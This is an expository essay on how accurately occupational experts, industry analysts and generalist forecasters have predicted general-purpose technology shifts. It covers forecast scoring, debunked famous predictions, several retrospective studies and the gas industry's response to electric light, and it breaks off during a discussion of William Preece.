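# How well occupational and industry experts have anticipated general-purpose technology shifts

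## What counts as an insider's forecast, and how can it be judged?

When a new technology spreads through an economy, people in the trades it affects say what they expect from it. Gas engineers did so when electric light arrived, as did newspaper editors when the internet came, and radiologists are now doing so with artificial intelligence. Banks and research firms also pay analysts to forecast whole industries. Comparing such forecasts with what happened can help show whether knowing a field from the inside makes someone better or worse at predicting its future.

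Economists call the largest of these new technologies "general-purpose." Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared the age of electricity with the age of computing, use a three-part definition from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes further invention easier in the fields that adopt it. For example, a factory owner with electric motors, or a bank with a computer, can try products and ways of working that were impractical before.

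Electricity meets all three conditions. It spread to lighting, factories, trains and kitchens, got cheaper for decades, and led to many new appliances and machines. Computing did much the same, starting with scientific calculation and moving into payrolls, banking and telephone exchanges. Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that the two eras are similar, disagreeing with the economist Robert Gordon, who had argued in 2000 that information technology does not measure up to electricity. They disagree about how much growth computers would bring, but both sides accept that computers spread.

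The internet and the smartphone are harder to classify. The internet connects computers, and a smartphone is a small computer with a radio. Both improved largely because chips did, so economists often group them into one long era of information technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a US government report on science, instead lists the internet separately, alongside semiconductors and digital technology. The grouping matters little for judging forecasts, because a travel agent who had used a computer for years still had to form a new opinion about the web.

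### Who is forecasting, and about what

The insiders whose record is in question are practitioners and industry analysts. A practitioner works in the field that the new technology affects. For example, William Orton was president of Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, when the telephone appeared in 1876. Western Union was an incumbent, a firm already established in an industry when the new technology arrives. An industry analyst is paid by a bank, broker or market research firm to follow and forecast an industry, for example by publishing estimates of camera makers' sales for the next year. Builders, who develop or sell the technology, are a separate group because they have something to sell and may know the machine much better than the trade it is about to enter. IBM's staff were builders in the early 1950s, when they took the plan for a scientific computer around the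 country looking for customers.

Generalist forecasters make predictions about many subjects without special knowledge of any one. The novelist Edward Bellamy was an early example. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes his description of people at home in slippers, using an electric connection to choose among that day's entertainments in every city on Earth. Today's generalists often enter forecasting tournaments, and those with the best measured accuracy are called superforecasters.

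Some insiders belong to more than one group. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician, both used and built calculating machines. In about 1951 he told a visitor that three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. According to an account relayed in Landau's *Three digital computers*, Hartree told this story against himself for the rest of his life.

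It also matters what a forecast is about. In 1876, someone could have predicted what the telephone would be able to do, such as whether it would carry clear speech for ten miles or a thousand. They could also have predicted how many people would adopt it and when, how it would change the daily work of telegraph clerks and stockbrokers, or how it would affect jobs and firms, such as whether Western Union would still dominate in 1900.

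A forecast can be right on one of these and wrong on another. In 1926 the radio pioneer Lee De Forest supposedly said that television might be technically feasible but was a commercial impossibility, which would make him right about capability and wrong about adoption. (American Heritage seems to have taken the remark from *The Experts Speak*, an anthology of failed predictions that printed at least one invented quotation, so it is better used as an illustration than as evidence about De Forest.) Many early telephone enthusiasts expected the device to bring concerts and news into the home, and in 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. The enthusiasts were right that people would want entertainment delivered to their homes, but the business later went to radio instead of the telephone.

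In 1878, a post office official told his colleague Theodore Vail that telephone companies would outnumber sewing machine companies within a year or two, and that Vail was a fool to join one. The official expected many new firms but badly misjudged the prospects of the one Vail was joining. Vail went on to become the most important executive in AT&T's history.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date and a clear outcome before anyone can grade it, as in "More than half of large American banks will own a computer by 1965." "Computers will transform banking" has no date or clear outcome. A careful forecaster will also attach a probability to the forecast.

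The usual grade for such a forecast is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Suppose the banks do buy their computers. A forecaster who said 70% gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who said 20% gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. For a whole set of forecasts, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the average as

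BS = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the probability for event i, yᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on what happened, and n is the number of forecasts. The result lies between 0 and 1. Some researchers use a second version, found in *Calibration in Context* (2026), which adds up the squared errors on every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". On a yes/no question this doubles everything, so the same two forecasters would get 0.18 and 1.28. Anyone comparing scores from two studies has to check which version each one used.

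Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes p and announces q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The last term is a penalty for announcing anything other than what one believes. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say so, but 0.30 if they say 100%, perhaps because confident forecasters are more likely to be invited back. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, the term used in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013).

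A single score can't separate luck from skill, so researchers look at many forecasts at once, and one thing they check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the things she calls 20% likely about 20% of the time, and so on. This is a real virtue but a cheap one, because a forecaster can have it and know nothing about individual cases. *Calibration in Context* splits the average score into three parts:

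average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well the forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by predicting the average rate for every event.

Here is an invented case. Ten new machines come on the market, and three of them succeed. Three forecasters have given their probabilities in advance:

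| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% for five, including the three successes; 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Cal | 100% for the same five; 0% for the rest | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but do not help a buyer. Ben and Cal know the same amount about the machines, since they picked the same five, but Cal's overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of that knowledge. An insider could easily be like Cal. By the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, a useful forecast has to score better than the average rate would, and Cal's forecasts barely do.

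Many forecasts about technology are quantities (sales, jobs, prices) with no probability attached. A natural test of these is whether the expert did better than a rule that requires no expertise. Two common rules are the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent trend linearly or exponentially. Suppose a device sold 10,000 units last year and 20,000 this year. For next year, the no-change forecast is 20,000, linear extrapolation gives 30,000, and exponential extrapolation gives 40,000. If an analyst predicts 28,000 and actual sales are 38,000, the analyst was more accurate than the no-change forecast but less accurate than both extrapolations.

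The no-change rule is surprisingly hard to beat because most industries stay roughly the same in most years. An analyst who predicts "no major change" every year for ten years, and is wrong only in the year the industry collapses, is right 90% of the time. Whether that is a good record depends on what the forecasts were for.

### Why famous bad predictions prove little

Most people meet this subject through lists of experts' embarrassing predictions. According to USENIX's *Who said that?*, a typical example, IBM's Thomas Watson saw a world market for five computers, the computer maker Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to want one at home, Bill Gates said 640K of memory was enough for anybody, and the patent commissioner Charles Duell said everything had already been invented.

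Even if every line were genuine, the list could not show that experts forecast badly, because its compilers picked the entries for being wrong. If a thousand engineers made one forecast each and nine hundred were right, the hundred wrong forecasts would still be enough to fill a book, and its readers would never hear of the others. To find out how often experts are right, one has to start from all the forecasts in some body of material, as people who collect and score old forecasts have tried to do.

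The quotations are also often not genuine. Kevin Maney, a *USA Today* journalist and biographer of Watson, checked about half a dozen of the best-known technology quotations and found only one that held up, according to Ed Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005). Scientific American found no evidence for the Gates line, which Gates denies. Its columnist did easily find a real Gates forecast that failed, his 2004 claim that spam would be solved in two years. That forecast was too optimistic, a kind of error the classic lists rarely include. Olsen did make his remark, in 1977, but his own family used computers at home, and according to the fact-checking site Snopes, he did not mean a desktop machine of the modern kind.

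The story of the patent official who thought invention was finished is older than Duell's time in office. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found a close version in a New York electrical journal of 1883, about an unnamed examiner who had resigned some forty years earlier to paint portraits. A remark by the commissioner Henry Ellsworth may have contributed to the story. In 1843 he told Congress that the pace of progress seemed "to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was using rhetoric to emphasize how fast patents were growing, and he planned for more of them in the same report. Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* shows that the words attributed to Duell appear in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, where an office boy says them in a comic sketch.

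How the joke became Duell's opinion is unclear. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced the line after seeing it in corporate advertisements in 1985. The advertiser pointed Sass to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) had copied the line from *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), which gave no source. Duell's report for 1899 suggests he held the opposite view. He recorded growth from 435 patents in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, and asked Congress to help improve the patent system.

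**Watson.** Shapiro, in *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market “For About Five Computers”?*, could trace the line attributed to Watson no further back than 1981, to the same *Facts and Fallacies*. An earlier version appeared in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 1965, but that is still more than twenty years after Watson supposedly said it. IBM believes the line garbles something his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders in April 1953 about one model, the IBM 701. The company had shown some 20 possible customers a paper plan for the machine, which rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The sales team expected five orders and got 18.

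The real episode was a builder's short-term forecast of adoption for one product, and it was too low by a factor of more than three. (Watson Jr. gave different figures in his memoirs, with 11 firm customers and 10 likely ones.) Some scientists did hold the sweeping opinion that legend attributes to Watson. Hartree was one, and Howard Aiken, who had designed some of the first large computers, recalled in 1952 that people had once thought half a dozen machines in research laboratories would be enough for the United States. The computer engineer Gordon Bell pointed out that Watson's supposed remark of 1943, had he made it, would have held true for about ten years. Because the remark doesn't specify a period, we can't say whether it failed as a forecast.

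**Western Union.** The memo in which a Western Union committee calls the telephone idiotic seems to have first reached print in 1968, in an engineering journal, when Richard Levine combined two versions then circulating among engineers. It supposedly answered an offer from Alexander Graham Bell's backers to sell the company his telephone patent for $100,000. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a blog that builds on research by the telephone historian Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text in newspapers up to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. The memo is usually addressed to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but he was a railroad lawyer who never held that post. UPF's *c) This 'telephone' device is of no value* (2019), a page from a Spanish university, still presents the memo as fact.

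Western Union probably did receive some kind of offer. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, cites letters by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's chief backer and later his father-in-law, which suggest talks from October 1876 to December 1877. Western Union's own letterbooks don't mention any talks before February 1878. The famous price rests on the recollection of Bell's assistant (another Thomas Watson) more than thirty-five years later. A refusal was not obviously foolish. In January 1878 Hubbard privately doubted that anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patents, and thought the valuable features were in the 1877 patents. Wolff (1976), in *Innovation*, called Western Union's decision not "so ridiculous after all".

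The best evidence for what Orton thought comes from Depew, who asked him for advice in 1876 when he had the chance to buy a sixth of Bell's invention for $10,000. According to Depew's 1924 memoir, Orton called the telephone a toy and added that if it had any value, Western Union already had a better claim to it through the patents of Bell's rival Elisha Gray. Both forecasts, one about adoption and the other about which firm would win, were wrong. Western Union left the telephone business to Bell under an 1879 contract.

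But Orton probably didn't believe the first one. His company spent about $1 million on telegraph and telephone patents during his presidency, and it hired Thomas Edison to design a telephone, which went into production the year after Orton spoke to Depew. Wondermark attributes the dismissal partly to hatred of Hubbard, but Hochfelder found that the two men were on friendly terms and socialized occasionally, and that Orton once had Hubbard home to dinner. The risk that Depew might finance a competitor is enough to explain why Orton dismissed the telephone. His spending on telephones is probably a better guide to his expectations than what he said about them.

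## Do experts beat non-experts when old technology forecasts are scored?

Few researchers have scored a large collection of old technology forecasts and also looked at how much each forecaster knew about the subject. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with the outcomes. Electric power, the telephone, the car and radio all spread during that period.

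Wise's sample contained 1,556 published predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a review of research on expert forecasting. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, Wise chose predictions that he could judge to be right or wrong and sorted them into 18 areas, such as computers, factory automation and new materials.

Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true, which is a fairly lenient test. Wise also checked whether the predictors had general technical expertise and whether they had expertise in the specific subject. An electrical engineer writing about aircraft would have only the first. Wise concluded that "one expert (or non-expert) appears to be as good a predictor as another." General expertise had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and specific expertise had none.

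Armstrong describes the result a little differently, saying that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. Both accounts could be right if the difference was too small to rule out chance. If half of the 1,556 predictions came from specialists, Wise would probably have detected a true advantage of seven percentage points or more, but could easily have missed one of two or three points. So specialist knowledge may have improved accuracy, but probably not by much.

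The study could understate the specialists' advantage for two reasons. The specialists and the outsiders did not answer the same questions, and specialists may have attempted harder ones. A forecasting tournament in 2022 avoided this problem by giving AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Also, the non-experts' predictions had been selected for publication, so these people had probably read and thought about the subject. Wise's result therefore doesn't show that an average member of the public knew as much about the future of a technology as a specialist did.

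Armstrong thinks that a little knowledge helps and that more adds almost nothing, so he advises anyone who wants a forecast of change to hire the cheapest expert. In one study he describes, Austin Grigg played ten-minute interviews with three clients to psychologists with doctorates, to trainees and to undergraduates, and asked them to predict how each client would fill out personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both did better than the undergraduates.

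Most of his evidence comes from finance and psychology, though, and finance is a special case because share prices already reflect much of what specialists know, leaving them little to profit from. He had less evidence on technology. Besides Wise's study, he cites one from 1950 in which Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick asked 26 experts in the social and natural sciences to forecast 123 events in their fields. Accuracy increased with expertise, but only weakly. Philip Tetlock later found a similarly small benefit among political experts.

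The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars collected 1970s predictions about technology trends from books, magazines and industry reports, and also found that experts did no better than others. About 20% of the forecasts were accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* in The Christian Science Monitor. That is less than half of Wise's rate. Schnaars was interested in technologies that were expected to succeed but failed, so his collection may contain a disproportionate number of optimistic forecasts.

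### The subject matters more than the forecaster

The accuracy of experts and non-experts in Wise's sample may have differed by a few percentage points, but accuracy across subject areas differed by up to 60. O'Reilly reports that 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials were right, against 18% of 22 forecasts about housing. Even with so few forecasts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The median area scored 45%, and half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%.

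Later studies found the same unevenness. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the panel was eight people with backgrounds in various sciences, some from industry and some from universities. They rated each forecast independently on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

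About 45% of the forecasts passed. In computing and communication, about 80% did, but in every other field fewer than half did. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. Those it rated lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

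Kahn and Wiener were not computer specialists. Kahn was known for his work on nuclear strategy, and their book covered subjects from medicine to missile defence. They forecast computing well and most other things badly, but greater knowledge of computing is unlikely to be the reason. Albright suggested that computers and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and that anyone could see the trend and extend it.

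*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Ten senior civilian US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, and each judged only those in fields they felt qualified to assess. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to the scientists who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

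Forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. The lowest category, at 0.50, was weapons that hit a target the shooter can see, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious. Albright's explanation may apply here too, since sensors and command systems depend on chips.

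The forecasters in the collection were a mixed group, so comparing them could also have helped to answer the question about expertise. They included US Army officers, a defence analyst, the Brookings Institution scholar Michael O'Hanlon and a journalist who had compiled other people's forecasts for *U.S. News & World Report*. Twelve of the forecasts came from *The War in 2020*, an adventure novel that Ralph Peters wrote while he was an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters because they thought it unfair to judge a novel by its accuracy, and because they had removed the caveats O'Hanlon had attached to his forecasts.

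In Wise's sample, predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This matters for practitioners because a gas engineer or an editor who worries about a new technology is mostly worried about its effects on jobs, prices and daily work.

Someone who forecasts adoption has to know both what the device can do and who will pay for it. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool concluded that the best early forecasts about the telephone combined technical and market analysis. For example, in an 1878 letter to British investors, Alexander Graham Bell described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, much like gas and water pipes, so that any subscriber could be connected to any other. He also listed customers to approach first, such as bankers, merchants and newspaper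 offices.

Bell was a builder with shares to promote, and this letter would look like salesmanship if it had turned out wrong. But he had to persuade investors both that the network would work and that people would use it. A telegraph engineer could judge whether it would work without thinking about demand, and a merchant could judge demand without thinking about the engineering.

### Why some studies report 14% accuracy and others 76%

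Kott and Perconti's 0.76 looks far better than most other results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) covers forecasts of when particular technologies would arrive. According to Kott and Perconti, the success rate was 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for forecasts eleven or more years ahead.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, in either direction. Kott and Perconti counted it as true if the technology existed by 2020, however early it had appeared. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a robot scout vehicle for 2020, and an army first used one in 2005. The forecast looked 25 years ahead, so Fye and colleagues would allow an error of seven and a half years. Because the vehicle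 arrived fifteen years early, they would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as entirely true.

Their rule is lenient in other ways too. A working prototype that had passed its tests was enough, in any technologically developed country, even if no army had bought it. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, but it means they scored capability and not adoption. They also rewrote cautious statements ("X may be available if research goes well") as plain ones ("X will be available"), which could lower or raise a forecaster's score depending on what happened.

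The scorers were Army scientists judging technologies that people like them had spent decades developing, and the paper's two authors held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory. Their background made them well informed but may also have made them generous. The leniency is clearest in one of the paper's alternative measures, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to a promising area of research that is still active. By that measure, 89% of the forecasts were correct, including some for equipment that nobody had yet built.

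Kott and Perconti also point out that they scored only the predictions forecasters had made, so the score would not have changed if all five sources had failed to mention an important new weapon. They consider such omissions as serious as false predictions. Nearly all the studies here have the same problem.

### Experts' judgment against trend lines

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to a wider range of subjects. The work was for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that wanted to know which kinds of long-range forecast it could trust. It chose 17 documents, 16 of which were usable, published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments and international organisations. Analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 761 assessable forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, and established the outcomes of 435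 of them. A senior analyst then checked each result.

Mullins compared methods instead of people. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Where most of the forecasts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in data | 80 | 48% | UN on city populations, NASA on space |
| Discussing trends without such calculations | 37 | 41% | NASA on space technology |
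| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% | UN and US government reports on the world economy and environment |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | OECD on the world economy, Kahn and Wiener |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | RAND's 1964 survey |

On these figures, experts appear to forecast poorly. Mullins estimated that someone picking dates at random would succeed 21% of the time. The report concludes that every method beat random guessing, but its statistical test can't support that claim. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and would have rejected that assumption only if the results were bad enough. After Mullins removed a few extreme cases, the experts had 10 successes in 58 attempts, when guessing would have produced about 12. That shortfall is too small to show that they were worse than guessing, but the result is no evidence that they were better.

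However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. It was one of the first large Delphi surveys, in which experts give forecasts anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Its experts made forecasts up to fifty years ahead on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space travel. Half of the forecasts in the top row of the table were about the growth of cities. Most of the people who will live in a city in twenty years' time have already been born, so a trend line should predict its growth well, but a panel of demographers might have done just as well.

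The table's labels are also misleading. NASA's staff were surely experts on space technology, and they also built it, but the table lists their forecasts as trend analysis because they wrote about trends. Their *Outlook for Space* extended trends in data, and 19 of its 28 forecasts succeeded. So part of Mullins's finding is that experts who start from past data do better than experts who simply give their opinion. This doesn't show that a person without expertise could have drawn the right trend lines.

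An earlier study from the same firm, by Fye and colleagues, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's trimmed sample, the experts in the RAND survey did worse than quantitative trends on both counts, though they had also taken on much harder subjects. Of the 58 events the experts predicted, 19 happened at some point, compared with 52 of 78 for the trends. When the predicted events did happen, the experts' dates were off by ten years on average, compared with about five and a half for the trends.

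The events from the RAND survey that came true did so, on average, about six years earlier than the experts had expected. This average leaves out the events that never happened, because they have no date to compare, so it can make the experts look more pessimistic than they were. It may also include forecasts that the analysts misread. One was that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942. The analysts suspected that in cases like this the experts had meant something more advanced.

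RAND takes a more favourable view of its own survey in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), which states that 82 authorities took part and that many of their predictions came true, giving artificial organs as an example. This is compatible with a success rate of 16%, since an article needs only ten or so correct predictions as examples, and RAND counts the prediction of artificial organs as correct regardless of when they arrived.

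### The most specialised experts are the most optimistic

Respondents to a Delphi survey usually rate their own knowledge of each topic, so a researcher can compare the answers of those who rate themselves highest with everyone else's. Tichy (2002) did this in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, using two large technology surveys, one from Germany in 1993 and the other from Austria in 1998.

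The higher people rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated themselves highest, people who worked in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. They were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how new it was, and whether their side could take the lead in exploiting it commercially. Tichy thinks the experts were optimistic because they were personally involved and underestimated how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it.

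The experts were most optimistic about the least pioneering innovations and about organisational ones, meaning changes in how people work together. The technology itself is seldom the main obstacle in these cases. This pattern fits well with Tichy's explanation and with Wise's finding that people forecast the effects of machines less accurately than the machines themselves.

Tichy compares groups of experts with each other, not with the public or generalist forecasters. A respondent with a middling self-rating might be an engineer in a neighbouring field, and the study doesn't show whether such a person would forecast better than a well-read journalist. Tichy was also writing only four years after the Austrian survey, when most of the outcomes presumably still lay in the future. The top experts were more optimistic than their colleagues, and they could still have turned out to be right.

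Checks of older surveys against outcomes give some reason to doubt that experts forecast better than non-experts. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the original contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. A smaller survey by Parente and Anderson-Parente, described by Kott and Perconti, did better. In 1981, its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, they had been right about 13. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result was probably more than luck. It may have helped that half of the forecasts were of things that would not happen, which experts are seldom asked to list.

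Tichy considers self-rating a good way to find people who know a subject, and recommends surveying these top experts alongside less specialised ones from different kinds of employer. A company that asks only its own engineers about a new product gets the views of the group he found most prone to optimism.

### Specialists against professional futurists

Another group to compare with field experts is professional futurists, who make predictions about many fields for a living. Few of them track how accurate their predictions are, and audiences tend to reward striking predictions more than cautious ones.

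Kahn and Wiener were unusual in stating their confidence, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive by 2000. He points out that their book gives probabilities of up to 83% for a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought those on the first list were more probable than that. If they gave every item 92.5% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.47. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a much better score of 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, that they thought only that most items had a good chance. Even at 75% per item, the score would be 0.34.

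H. G. Wells, a novelist, seems to have done much better. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, summarising an article by Paul Crabtree, reports that about 80% of the dozens of predictions in his 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. But "at least partly right" is an easy test, and people still check Wells's forecasts because he is famous for having made good ones, so his record shows only that it is possible for an outsider to forecast well.

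A forecaster's score can depend heavily on who grades it, as the record of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technological progress, shows. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 127 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. A blogger who graded the list Diamandis had relied on arrived at 7%. The gap between those two graders is far larger than any gap between experts and non-experts in these studies.

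The same blogger scored other well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and none of those with enough clear predictions to grade got above 10%. People with deep knowledge of a field did far better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50% for his predictions about the software industry. Microsoft's early leaders, including Bill Gates, were too vague about dates to receive a percentage, but they had been very good at judging which technologies would matter.

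This is weak evidence against Wise's finding that specialists had little or no advantage, because the blogger picked the successful forecasters from memory. Lists of famous bad predictions have the same problem in reverse. Yegge's 50% is also close to the 45% of the median area in Wise's study, so the contrast comes mostly from how badly the futurists did. The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score, 100%. He mostly made cautious predictions and bet against other people's extreme ones, which takes good judgment about what bets to accept but not deep knowledge of a technology.

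Some of the experts' advantage may still be real. Kurzweil extended trends, the method that did best in Mullins's comparison, but he extended them much too far. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Actual gains in rich countries were a small fraction of that. He also expected computers to speed up at an ever-increasing rate. Extending that trend took no expertise, but chip engineers understood why it was about to slow, and at the time they widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

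## Did gas and factory engineers foresee what electricity would do?

Scoring hundreds of old forecasts together rarely shows why any one failed. For electricity, enough share prices, journal articles and engineering papers survive to follow two groups more closely, the people who sold gas light and the engineers who ran factory machinery. The gas sellers said electric light was no threat, and their sales were consistent with that for well over a decade. The factory engineers welcomed electric motors, but at first mostly for a minor reason.

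### The gas scare of October 1878

In 1878, gas was one of the safest investments in Britain. According to The Spectator, a weekly magazine, British investors owned every gasworks in the United Kingdom and probably more than half of those in foreign cities. Profits were so regular that trustees who held gas shares saw no point in selling them.

Electric light already existed, mainly as the arc lamp, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. An arc lamp was far too bright for a living room, and its rods needed constant adjustment. A generator that ran one lamp well usually ran several badly. To compete with gas indoors, electric lighting needed many small lamps that ran from one generator and could be switched on and off separately. Engineers called this problem the subdivision of the electric light.

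On Tuesday, October 8, *The Times* published a message in which Thomas Edison said he had just solved it. The paper also printed an excited description from the *New York Sun*, which put the cost at about a twentieth that of gas. Edison would not reveal anything about his method until he had his patents. But he had recently invented the phonograph, and the British public was ready to believe him. Within days, many gas shares had fallen by 5–10%.

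Shareholders had stayed calm when several earlier electric lamps appeared. They knew arc lighting was expensive, and they had heard what The Spectator called "quasi-scientific statements" that nobody could divide the current finely enough for ordinary use.

Gas officials in New York were just as calm about Edison. According to *The Electric Light*, the New Zealand *Thames Star*'s summary of interviews in the *New York Herald*, the president of the Manhattan Gas Company called the invention a "beautiful philosophical toy" that was useless for general purposes, and thought gas companies had nothing to fear. ("Philosophical" then meant scientific.) The editor of the *American Gas Light Journal* had just toured English and French laboratories to study electric light, and had seen nothing to suggest that it would ever replace gas in ordinary homes.

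The editor mainly complained that the light was too intense up close and too weak from far away. That was a fair criticism of the lamps he had seen, but Edison was promising a different kind of lamp. A gas company president who talks to a newspaper during a panic over gas shares has as much reason to sound unworried as William Orton had when he called the telephone a toy.

British gas companies acted as if electricity were a real threat. In 1879, Parliament received 35 private bills from various bodies seeking powers to use electric light. The House of Commons appointed a committee to consider whether local authorities and, as Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records, gas companies should have such powers. The chemist Lyon Playfair chaired the committee, and the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* went to the printers that June.

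Gordon, who worked in Britain's electricity business from its beginnings, writes in *The State and Electrical Distribution* that the gas companies had claimed a monopoly of the streets for lighting of any kind. The committee rejected their claim. It recommended helping local authorities experiment with electric light, but thought it too early for a general law. According to Hansard, the official responsible for private bills told the Commons in late July that no gas company had received power to use electric light. Seven local bodies received such powers for a limited term, and most could raise only about £5,000.

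The Spectator's writer, a generalist, had foreseen some of this. The magazine thought Edison had probably divided the light, but doubted the price and expected underground wiring to be expensive. It thought energetic gas companies could sell the new light themselves and take most of the profit, though Parliament had now closed the easiest way for them to do so. A note elsewhere in the same issue said the revolution in lighting would take at least two years, and it took longer.

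### Preece's argument that nobody could divide the light

William Preece was an electrical engineer at the Post Office, which ran Britain's telegraphs. He had no gasworks to defend, and he surely knew more about electric currents than most gas managers did. His signed article *Gas Versus Electricity* opened the January 23, 1879, issue of *Nature* (vol. 19, pp. 261–262).

Preece found the panic hard to understand because no new discovery about electricity could explain it. He called Edison's "supposed discoveries" unworthy of attention. He also had practical evidence. Parliament had tried gas and electric light for several months each in its clock tower and had chosen gas. The lighthouse authority had experimented with electric light since 1857 but had installed it in only three lighthouses. A trial at Billingsgate was a fiasco, and on Holborn Viaduct all the lamps sometimes went out at once.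 Gas lighting was also improving. Two new gas lamps in Waterloo Road gave 500 candles of light, and enriching gas with naphthalene vapour made a burner at least five times as bright.

This is a good description of electric lighting in January 1879. Edison had already announced his lamp, but he did not have a good one until late that year. But Preece's argument about circuits would also have ruled out lamps nobody had built yet. He wrote that the light from each lamp falls with the square of the number of lamps if they are connected in a line, and with the cube if the current divides among them. By the cube rule, ten lamps would each give a thousandth of the light of a single lamp. In another address, quoted in van der Kooij's history of the electric light, Preece called subdivision "an absolute ignis fatuus" (a will-o'-the-wisp).

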